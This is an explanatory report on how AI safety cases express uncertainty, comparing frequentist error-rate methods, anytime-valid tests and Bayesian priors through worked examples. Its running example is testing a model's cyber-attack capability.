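# Expressing uncertainty in AI risk estimates: Bayesian and frequentist approaches in safety cases

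## Safety cases, risk estimates and two meanings of probability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently begun writing them too, because they have to justify releasing systems that could do serious harm. A safety case almost never removes all doubt, and people disagree about how to express what remains. Frequentist statisticians define probability as how often something happens over many repetitions, while Bayesians define it as how strongly someone should believe a claim, given the evidence. Some safety engineers put little trust in either kind of figure and care more about whether the argument is sound.

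*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and with which safeguards. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. Besides listing the tests the system passed, the developer has to explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable.

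### From nuclear licences to AI models

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the practice to Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, under which every nuclear plant needs a licence and the licence holder must maintain an adequate safety case. Other industries followed after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers with large stocks of dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry followed later, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. According to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), the first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation.

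The change moved work from the regulator to the operator. Under the older rules a regulator told a factory which device to inspect and when. Under a safety case regime the regulator sets the goal, the operator explains how it will meet that goal, and the regulator challenges the explanation. Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case. One operator, while writing its own, noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on changes. However, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of the practice in six British industries, reports criticism that a "tick-box" attitude to safety cases contributed to accidents. The review also found little evidence on how well safety cases work.

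Buhl and colleagues give two main reasons to adopt safety cases for AI. Writing out the argument exposes gaps in a risk assessment, and developers can choose whatever methods suit a particular system, which helps when the methods change every few months. Google DeepMind (2025) adopted a rule that a model with certain dangerous capabilities goes on general release only after a governance body has approved its safety case. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the duty begins when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a threshold at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of sufficiently capable models make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

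Safety engineers have reservations about safety cases for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI developers mostly build the argument after the model exists. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of its safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, also note that developers do not currently give a safety case to customers who build on their models.

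### A worked example: help for a cyber attacker

Cyber attack is a natural example because every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names it as a key risk in its safety framework (Frontier Model Forum, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, 2026). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model would not materially help an attacker. It uses an inability argument, namely that the model could not give such help even with its safeguards switched off.

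The top-level claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues first split it into a claim about known kinds of attack and a claim about novel ones. For the known kinds, the developer lists the easiest routes to harm. In one, a technically minded non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer substitutes exercises in which the model has to break into deliberately vulnerable software. The lowest-level claim, which evidence can settle, is that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on a particular set of exercises.

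Every step down depends on an assumption, such as that the list of routes is complete or that the exercises resemble real attacks. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine such a step. Goemans and colleagues want developers to include the defeaters in the safety case.

This argument no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The developer of such a model has to base its safety case on safeguards instead. The inability argument still works for weaker models, and it is simple enough to show where a safety case uses numbers.

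The lowest-level figure is a test score. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI limits this figure to its own testing setup, tasks like those in its suite, and a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task.

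A failure probability, written p, is the chance that one trial or one use of the system produces a given failure, which is different from a score over many tasks. AISI also runs models against a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The "failure" here is the model completing the attack, which GPT-5.5 did in 3 of 10 attempts. The obvious estimate of p for that model on that network is 30%.

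At a higher level, a developer may want a risk estimate for a whole scenario, covering both the likelihood and severity of harm. Buhl and colleagues sketch a threshold that makes a risk unacceptable if the chance of an event killing 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. To get from p to such a figure, the developer also has to estimate other factors, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how well their targets defend themselves. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker already has access at the start. Goemans and colleagues stated their own threshold in words because they thought that tying test results to a numerical one would imply a rigour that nobody can yet deliver.

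Finally, someone who has read the entire case can ask how confident to be in its top-level claim.

### Confidence in a claim and probability inside it

That last number is easy to confuse with the scenario risk, since both are probabilities concerning safety. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish them using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts that tomorrow will be sunny. In the past, 1 in 20 of the forecaster's predictions of sun turned out wrong. If that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can add that they are 95% confident in the forecast, which is a statement about the reliability of their forecasting rather than about the weather.

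In the same way, "the chance of a catastrophic attack with this model's help is below one in ten million per year" is a claim with a probability inside it. Confidence in the claim is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing it. Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that the deployed system will be safe as a function of both quantities, and they point out that a developer can trade one against the other. A claim of no cyber risk whatever is hard to support, so confidence in it will be low. A claim that losses above some amount have at most a 1% chance says less and can earn more confidence. (How confidence in the parts of an argument adds up to confidence in the whole is a further problem.)

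The distinction matters most when the claimed risk is tiny. Suppose a developer claims a risk of one in ten million per year and is 95% confident in the argument, but the risk could be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall risk is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Readers can't work this out from the one in ten million or the 95% alone.

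### Long-run frequency and degree of belief

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five meanings of "probability", with uses ranging from someone's view of which football team will win to the physical chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next minute. Two of these meanings matter for safety cases. The frequency meaning is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions. Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which depends on what a person knows and should change as that person learns more.

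Frequencies suit questions about repeatable events, such as how often GPT-5.5 would complete "The Last Ones" if AISI ran it thousands of times with the same settings, or how often a given test procedure would pass a dangerous model. But decision-makers most want to know how probable it is that a particular model would materially help an attacker. That question has no frequency answer as it stands, because there is only one such model and it either would help or wouldn't. One could treat the model as a random pick from a class of similar models, but someone would then have to choose the class.

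Degrees of belief answer that question directly, but two careful people with different background knowledge can give different answers, and a reader needs some reason to trust either. One reason would be calibration, meaning that the things a person calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The weather forecaster has a long enough record that the past frequency is a sensible degree of belief about tomorrow, so both meanings of probability lead to the same number. A developer with a new kind of model has no comparable record of earlier safety cases that turned out right or wrong. The analogy therefore explains what confidence in a claim means, but it doesn't give the developer a way to measure it.

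The two meanings of probability reflect two sources of uncertainty. GPT-5.5 completed the network attack on some attempts and failed on others, though the task stayed the same. This chance variation, called aleatory uncertainty, would remain even for someone who knew p exactly. Not knowing p is a lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty, which further attempts would reduce. Repeating the same tests would not fill every gap in knowledge, however. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and other long tasks might prove easier or harder for the models. The token limit can also make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.5 fully mastered five of those six tasks under the limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI lifted the limit. Someone who had seen only the limited runs could have blamed the model for a shortfall caused by the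 test.

Frequentists apply probability to chance variation and treat p as a fixed unknown number. Bayesians also use probability to describe their uncertainty about p.

### Two kinds of 95% interval

The practical difference shows in how each side reports a range. Take the 3 completions in 10 attempts, and assume that every attempt had the same chance p and that the attempts did not affect one another. (The calculations that follow use AISI's counts but are not AISI's own.)

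The likelihood is the probability of the observed result for each possible value of p. Here it is 120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷, which is about 0.27 if p is 30% and about 0.0008 if p is 2%. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability distribution over p before the test, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the posterior, the distribution after the test. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value of p with 95% probability according to the posterior. With a flat prior, which treats all values of p as equally plausible, the interval runs from 11% to 61%.

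A confidence interval needs no prior. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) defines it as an interval produced by a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a known share of repeated samples. For 3 out of 10, a standard procedure (the Clopper–Pearson method) gives a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. The 95% describes the procedure over repeated samples, not this particular interval. Morey and colleagues call it the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy to conclude that p lies between 7% and 65% with 95% probability.

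Suppose that out of every 1,000 models of some class, 999 complete the attack on 2% of attempts and one completes it on 30%. An evaluator tests each model ten times and computes a 95% interval for each. About 98% of the intervals contain the true p, so the procedure meets its 95% guarantee. Among the 999 weak models, 999 × 0.00083, or about 0.83, should score 3 out of 10 by luck on average. The strong model gets that score with probability 0.27. So when a model scores 3 out of 10, the chance that it is the strong one is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.83), or about 24%. The interval for that score, 7% to 65%, contains 30% and excludes 2%, so the probability that it contains the true value is also 24%. The 95% figure is correct for the procedure over all its uses, but it doesn't measure how often the interval is right among models that score 3.

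Trained people routinely make this mistake. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology to judge statements about a confidence interval, including the fallacy itself. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* describes colleagues who find that statement among the hardest to accept as false. Whether the error does harm depends on the case. A 2017 commentary with the same title as the 2016 paper, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, raises the possibility that some of these distinctions make no real difference in practice. With the flat prior, the difference hardly matters, since intervals of 11% to 61% and 7% to 65% would lead most people to the same decision. In the invented case, the difference is very large because the evaluator knew beforehand that strong models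 were rare.

Nobody has such a count for frontier models, and much of the dispute stems from its absence. Bayesians must explain where a prior for a new kind of system could come from, and frequentists must explain how a decision-maker should act without a prior. Both need test attempts that resemble what attackers will do after release. Those who prioritize the argument doubt that published figures account for every way they could be wrong, and would rather work on finding defeaters. All three groups still have to decide how much evidence is enough to release a model.

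## The frequentist view: methods with known error rates

Frequentists have the developer and the reviewer agree on a test and a passing result before anyone runs the test. They choose the test so that a dangerous model would seldom pass. This method does not give the probability that a particular model is safe. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the theory in the 1930s. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) traces the theory to the mathematician Émile Borel, who insisted that the criterion must come before the results.

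Frequentist tests are attractive for safety cases because their error rates do not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The user of a test limits its error probabilities in advance, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1992) stresses that these limits hold whichever hypothesis is correct. A reviewer who distrusts the developer can redo the arithmetic from the number of trials and failures without sharing the developer's beliefs. Somebody must still decide how high a failure probability is tolerable and how often a wrong pass is acceptable, and Neyman acknowledged that such choices are subjective. But people make them openly and before the data arrive, so a regulator can dispute the standard separately from the result.

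### The limit after zero failures

Suppose testers make n attempts to get forbidden help from a model with safeguards, and it refuses every time. A "failure" here is the model giving the help. If every attempt has the same failure probability p, and the attempts do not affect one another, then n clean attempts in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

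(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 300 attempts and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability p is 0.99%, or about 1%. If p were any higher, the testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for this limit for small clinical trials from the Clopper–Pearson method, used here in its one-sided form.

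A developer can also use the formula to calculate how many trials without a failure are needed to support a given limit p, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). If one trial fails, the equation gains a second term for the probability of exactly one failure. For 300 trials it becomes (1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05, and the limit rises from about 1% to about 1.6%. The developer can still support a given limit after one failure, but doing so takes more trials.

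| Upper 95% limit on p | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million |

Each tenfold cut in the limit takes ten times as many trials, which puts very small probabilities out of reach of testing alone.

The first column of trial counts follows a pattern that doctors use as a shortcut. The limit is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. For 10 patients, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Drug companies also use the rule. *Exploring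 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials, and that it can make a side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest rate that the data don't rule out, and it is a poor guess at the actual rate. After a trial on 60 people, for example, the limit is 5% for every side effect that nobody had, including those the drug cannot cause.

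*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a study reports no adverse effects, readers ask how many people the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Thoroughness also matters for AI tests with automated graders. If the grader misses half of the failures, 300 trials with no detected failures put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of failures it would catch, so the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 2%.

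The assumption that attempts don't affect one another also matters a great deal. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which failures come in clusters. A system with a 1% failure probability has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. Under their formula, that chance rises to 22% if each failure has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and to 73% if each has a 90% chance. The overall failure rate is the same, but a tester can easily miss the failures because they are clustered. Testers who try 300 rewordings of the same few prompts could have a similar problem.

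### Testing whether a capability is below a threshold

The zero-failure limit is one case of a hypothesis test, in which the tester starts from a hypothesis and rejects it if the data would be too surprising if it were true. The tester can err by rejecting a true hypothesis or by failing to reject a false one. Neyman advised testers to decide which error is worse and set up the test so that the worse one is rejecting a true hypothesis, because they control that error rate first.

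His example was a food additive that may cause cancer. For the manufacturer, the worse mistake may be to condemn a harmless product, so it tests the hypothesis that the additive is harmless. The consumer would rather test the hypothesis that it causes cancer, and have the experiment reject that. Reviewers of a safety case are in the consumer's position because they presume the system is unsafe. The hypothesis to test is therefore that the model is at or above the danger threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a developer who runs 299 trials and passes the model only if none shows a failure will pass a model at or above the threshold at most 5% of the time.

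The other error is failing a model that is below the threshold. The power of a test is its chance of avoiding that error, and it depends on how far below the threshold the model is. A model with p = 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, gets through 299 trials without a failure 74% of the time, but one with p = 0.5% does so only 22% of the time. The developer can improve these odds by planning a larger test that allows a failure. Allowing one failure in 473 trials keeps the chance of a wrong pass at 5% and raises the first model's chance of passing from 74% to 92%.

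The test is much easier to pass if the developer starts from the manufacturer's hypothesis, that the model is below the threshold. The model then passes unless the test produces strong evidence against that hypothesis, which a small test rarely does. Suppose a model would complete a simulated network attack on 10% of attempts. The probability that it fails all of ten attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a developer who reports no completions in ten has learned little about whether the model can do it one time in ten. Neyman called an experiment with a 2% chance of detecting a large effect "not worth performing", and complained that people often perform important experiments that weak.

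Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, show how to work out which claims a negative result supports. In their example, a tester takes 100 measurements and will reject the hypothesis that the true average is at most 12 if the sample average exceeds 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so the tester does not reject the hypothesis. This result barely tests the claim that the true average is at most 12.1, because a sample average of 12.3 or lower would turn up 84% of the time if the true average were 12.1. The result does support the claim that the true average is at most 13, because the sample average would almost certainly have exceeded 12.3 if the true average were higher than 13.

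The same reasoning applies to claims that a new model is no more capable than a predecessor already judged safe. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that it takes about 969 independent questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate. Under Miller's assumptions, the smallest difference a developer could detect as reliably with 198 questions is about 13 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. A result of "no significant difference" on the smaller test could therefore miss a substantial jump in capability. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, recommend that anyone claiming a negligible difference first state how large a difference would matter, then run an equivalence test, which requires them to show that the difference is smaller than that.

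### Testing until the model passes

All these error rates assume that the tester follows the plan. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because the table allows one failure there. After a second failure, the developer continues to 628, where the table allows two. Each of these tests would have been valid if the developer had chosen it at the start. But a model with p = 1% now has three chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 9.3%. Repeating the whole test is worse. If a developer reruns a 300-trial test after cosmetic changes and reports only the run with no failures, the same model is more likely than not to pass within 14 runs.

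Statisticians have complained since at least the 1940s about researchers collecting data until their results are significant, which the statistician Anscombe called "sampling to a foregone conclusion". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Patra and Jha simulated a study of a treatment with no effect, in which the researcher checks the data up to 100 times and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level. The simulation produced false positives in 37.6% of runs.

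AI developers have good reason to retest a model after fixing a failure, and if the fix works, the second test is a valid test of a better model. An outsider needs a record of every test the developer ran to distinguish this from repeating the test until the model passes. So the outsider has to check how the developer ran the trials as well as the arithmetic. Neyman learned this from Whitetop, a five-year American cloud-seeding experiment that its organizers called properly randomized. He found that on seeded days far less rain had fallen up to 180 miles away, mostly upwind, in the hours before the aircraft took off. He concluded that the randomization must have failed somewhere. He wanted the funders of such experiments to monitor the randomization as well as audit the spending.

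People who accept the likelihood principle, that only the data actually observed count as evidence, deny that the stopping rule matters. One failure in 473 trials gives the same likelihood function for p, up to a constant factor, whether the developer planned 473 trials or reached that number without planning to. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, replies that the likelihood principle rules out error probabilities from the start, so using it to argue against frequentist methods is circular.

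### Anytime-valid methods

Frequentists now have methods that let the tester check the results after every trial and stop at any time. These methods have roots in the 1940s and 1950s, but Ramdas and colleagues date the surge of interest to about 2017. The idea is easiest to understand as a bet.

A sceptic bets against the hypothesis that the failure probability p is 1% or more. The sceptic starts with one unit of money and stakes all the money in hand on each trial, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 1%. One possible bet multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, after a clean trial and by 0.1 after a failure. If p is 1%, the sceptic expects to break even, since 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If p is higher, the sceptic expects to lose money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that p is below 1%. The money in hand is called an e-value.

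The error rate follows from Ville's inequality (1939), which implies that someone who starts with one unit and cannot expect to gain has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units, however long the game lasts. If the developer passes the model only when the sceptic's money reaches 20 units, a model with p of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, no matter how often anyone checks the results or why they stop testing.

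With this bet, the money reaches 20 after 332 clean trials, compared with 299 for the fixed plan. If one failure occurs, it takes 587 trials, compared with 473 for a developer who had planned for one failure. The extra trials allow testing to continue after a bad result. A bolder sceptic could replicate the zero-failure test by staking everything on clean trials, which would reach 20 after exactly 299 of them but go bankrupt at the first failure.

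The tester can get a range for p, rather than a pass or fail, by playing the same game against every possible value of p at once and keeping the values that the sceptic has not yet discredited. This range can be updated after every trial, and the resulting series of ranges is called a confidence sequence. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses one to audit data labels. It places two bets against each candidate value, one that tends to win if the value is too low and one that tends to win if it is too high, and discards the value when either bet reaches 40 units. With at least 95% probability, every range in the sequence contains the true value, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that guarantee only for a single look at the data.

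Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI audits. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) consider a regulator who has certified a model and wants to check, using only its public interface, whether the developer has since changed the model's behavior. They tried their test on three small open models, removing the safety training to produce ten altered versions of each. For one of the three, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 responses, and it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

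An auditor who watches many kinds of behaviour at once has many chances of a false alarm. The standard correction multiplies the amount of money required for an alarm by the number of behaviours, so with ten behaviours it rises from 20 to 200. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that multiplying the winnings across behaviours instead can raise the alarm much sooner when many of them have gone wrong. Both this test and the regulator's start from the hypothesis that nothing is wrong, so the absence of an alarm is reassuring only to the extent that the test has the power to detect a problem.

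Searching for hidden weaknesses is harder still, because auditors choose each case based on earlier results and often examine only 10 to 50. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor bet that the system falls below a target on some sizeable group of inputs. They tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The auditor, who did not know the categories, learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In their experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

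An auditor needs longer to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the auditor has used up a budget fixed in advance, no valid procedure can do better than chance at certifying that the auditor will find nothing. In their simulations, auditors who were bad at finding weak spots often passed flawed systems. The statistics were still correct, because a pass meant only that the auditor's strategy had not found a failure. Someone who took a pass to mean that the system had no weak spots would be repeating Ms Rosy's mistake.

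### The probability that this system is safe

The main objection to this approach is that the decision-maker wants the probability that this system is safe, which an error rate does not provide. Suppose 1,000 models come up for approval, of which 950 are dangerous, with a failure probability of 1%, and 50 are safe, with a failure probability of 0.01%. The test with 299 trials passes about 47 of the dangerous models and 49 of the safe ones. It passes no more than 5% of dangerous models, as designed, but about half of the models it passes are dangerous.

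Neyman would defend the test as a policy. It kept out over 900 dangerous models, and it would have kept out about 95% of them whatever the mix of safe and dangerous models. Neyman pointed out that over a long series of unrelated decisions, in astronomy, road traffic or radiation biology, the frequency of the worse error will be close to the average of the rates that the researchers chose, so the policy does not need endless repetitions of the same test. He called a rule for acting on observations "inductive behavior" and contrasted it with reasoning about how believable a hypothesis is.

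A regulator may find that satisfying, but a developer with one model to release may not. Mayo and Spanos offer a reason that applies to the single case. If a student scores very high on a hard exam, and a student who had not mastered the material would almost never score so high, the score is good evidence that this student has mastered it. The low error rate matters because it shows that the exam would have exposed ignorance. On this view, a test shows "how well probed" a claim is, which differs from how probable it is.

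Frequentists can add that the probability of one half came from invented figures, the 950 and the 50. If the corresponding figures for frontier models are guesses, the answer is partly a guess. This is a good reason to report the error rate separately. But the share of dangerous models among those that pass still depends on the mix of candidates, whether or not anyone knows it. A regulator with good reason to think that most candidates are dangerous would be unwise to treat a pass at the 5% level as enough.

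Neyman accepted Bayes's formula but rejected priors that were not based on frequencies. He gave the example of a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients. The patients' true levels follow a frequency distribution, and a doctor who knew that distribution could use it as a prior to improve each measurement. Neyman also praised Herbert Robbins's "empirical Bayes" method, which estimates such a prior from the accumulated measurements.

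## The Bayesian view: degrees of belief updated by evidence

Neyman accepted a prior for the blood sugar clinic because the clinic had measured thousands of patients. Bayesians use the same formula even when no such data exist, but then someone has to state and defend the prior. That prior lets them calculate the probability that this particular system is safe.

A decision-maker can weigh that probability against the stakes. In the example where 950 of 1,000 candidate models are dangerous, a candidate that gets through 299 trials without a failure still has a 49% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. Release then does more good than harm on average only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, which requires 528 trials without a failure. If the harm were a hundred times the benefit, it would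 require 759. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes a similar approach for medicines. A company can quantify the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a useful one, then choose the criterion for a successful trial that gives the lowest expected loss.

Bayesians can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the odds on a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, trace the use of this ratio's logarithm as a measure of the weight of evidence to code-breaking in the Second World War. In the example, a safe model is about 20 times as likely as a dangerous one to pass 299 trials, so a pass multiplies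 the odds of safety by about 20. If an outside team then inspects the safeguards and reports favourably, and such a report is three times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, the chance of danger falls from 49% to 24%.

That multiplication is valid only if the inspectors don't tend to miss the same problems as the tests. Another round of similar tests would probably miss the same problems as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend following successful tests with something different, such as an analysis of the code, because people would already expect more tests to succeed.

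Drug regulators already accept combined evidence in some cases. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for a recurrent gut infection, after a late-stage trial whose main analysis used a Bayesian model to add data from an earlier trial. For software, Littlewood and Strigini expected only modest gains from combining evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and we started out knowing nothing about its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, far below the near-certainty that an aircraft or a reactor needs.

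### Why beliefs should follow the rules of probability

All this assumes that degrees of belief should obey the same rules as frequencies. The best-known argument for this is about betting and goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the first premise is that someone who believes a claim to degree q should find it acceptable to pay q × £100 for a ticket worth £100 if the claim is true, and to sell such a ticket at the same price. The second is a theorem that if a person's prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of bets on which that person loses whatever happens. The third is that it is irrational to be open to a certain loss, and the argument concludes that degrees of belief should obey the rules.

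For example, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a model is safe and 10% confident that it is unsafe. The bookmaker sells the assessor a ticket on each claim, for £95 and £10, and each ticket pays £100 if its claim is true. Exactly one claim is true, so the assessor spends £105 to receive £100. If the two figures added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no bookmaker can guarantee a profit in this way from someone whose prices obey the rules of probability.

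Most critics attack the first premise. People can hold a belief without being willing to bet on it, and an assessor who refuses every bet loses nothing. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that the argument ties a standard for beliefs to people's preferences, which are not clearly relevant to whether a belief is reasonable. Being willing to accept either of two bets also doesn't commit someone to accepting both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with four dollars needs two for the bus, so they might stake two dollars on either bet but never four on the pair.

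Ramsey's defenders reply that the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly £100, but the assessor values them at £105. This version of the argument works for people who use their degrees of belief to value their options, though it doesn't show that everyone must value them this way. A developer does roughly this when using probabilities to decide whether to release a model and how much to spend on safeguards.

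A related argument, due to the philosopher David Lewis, shows that someone who plans to update on new evidence by any rule other than Bayes's is open to a sure loss on a series of bets placed at different times. But neither argument helps an assessor choose a prior, because starting out 99% sure that a model is safe is as coherent as starting out 99% sure that it is dangerous.

### Updating on 300 clean trials

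The usual prior for a failure probability p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The numbers a and b set its shape. The likelihood of x failures in n independent trials is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x), so multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + n − x in place of b. Updating is just a matter of adding the failures to a and the successes to b. (A test suite made up of many different tasks, each with its own p, needs a hierarchical model.)

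The flat (or uniform) prior has a = b = 1. After 300 clean trials, a = 1 and b = 301, and the probability that p exceeds u is (1 − u)³⁰¹. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of 0.99%. The frequentist limit comes from the same equation with 300 in place of 301, so the two limits are almost identical. Littlewood and Strigini expected the two schools to agree within about a factor of ten unless the Bayesian starts with very strong beliefs.

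A uniform prior gives a 90% chance that the system fails more than one time in ten and only a 0.1% chance that it fails less than one time in a thousand, so it is not a neutral choice. It is also uniform on only one scale, and spreading belief evenly over the logarithm of p would give a different prior. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, comes from a rule that gives consistent answers on any scale. It puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and after 300 clean trials it gives a limit of about 0.64%.

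Developers usually care less about p itself than about what will happen after release. For a given p, the chance of no failure in the next m uses is (1 − p)^m. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density after n clean trials is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance over this density means integrating (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) from 0 to 1, and the answer is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 300 clean trials, the chance of another 300 clean uses is 301/601, or about 50%. The chance of a million clean uses is about 0.03%.

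The Jeffreys prior gives 71% and 1.7% for the same two predictions. Its 95% limit is about a third lower than the uniform prior's, but it makes a million clean uses nearly 60 times as likely. A system will probably complete a million uses without failure only if p is around one in a million or less, and 300 trials can barely distinguish such a system from one that fails once in 10,000 uses. Long-range predictions therefore depend mostly on the prior.

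### The argument from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators require aeroplanes to be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected in the combined operating life of all aeroplanes of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure per billion hours. Someone who knows nothing else about the system would need to see it run for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, without failure to give it an even chance of running another billion without failure.

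Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to reach such a conclusion with less testing. In their example, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million without failing. One prior that gives this result puts the chance of running for a million hours at 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points. They concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate such extreme reliability for complex software before it had been in use for a very long time.

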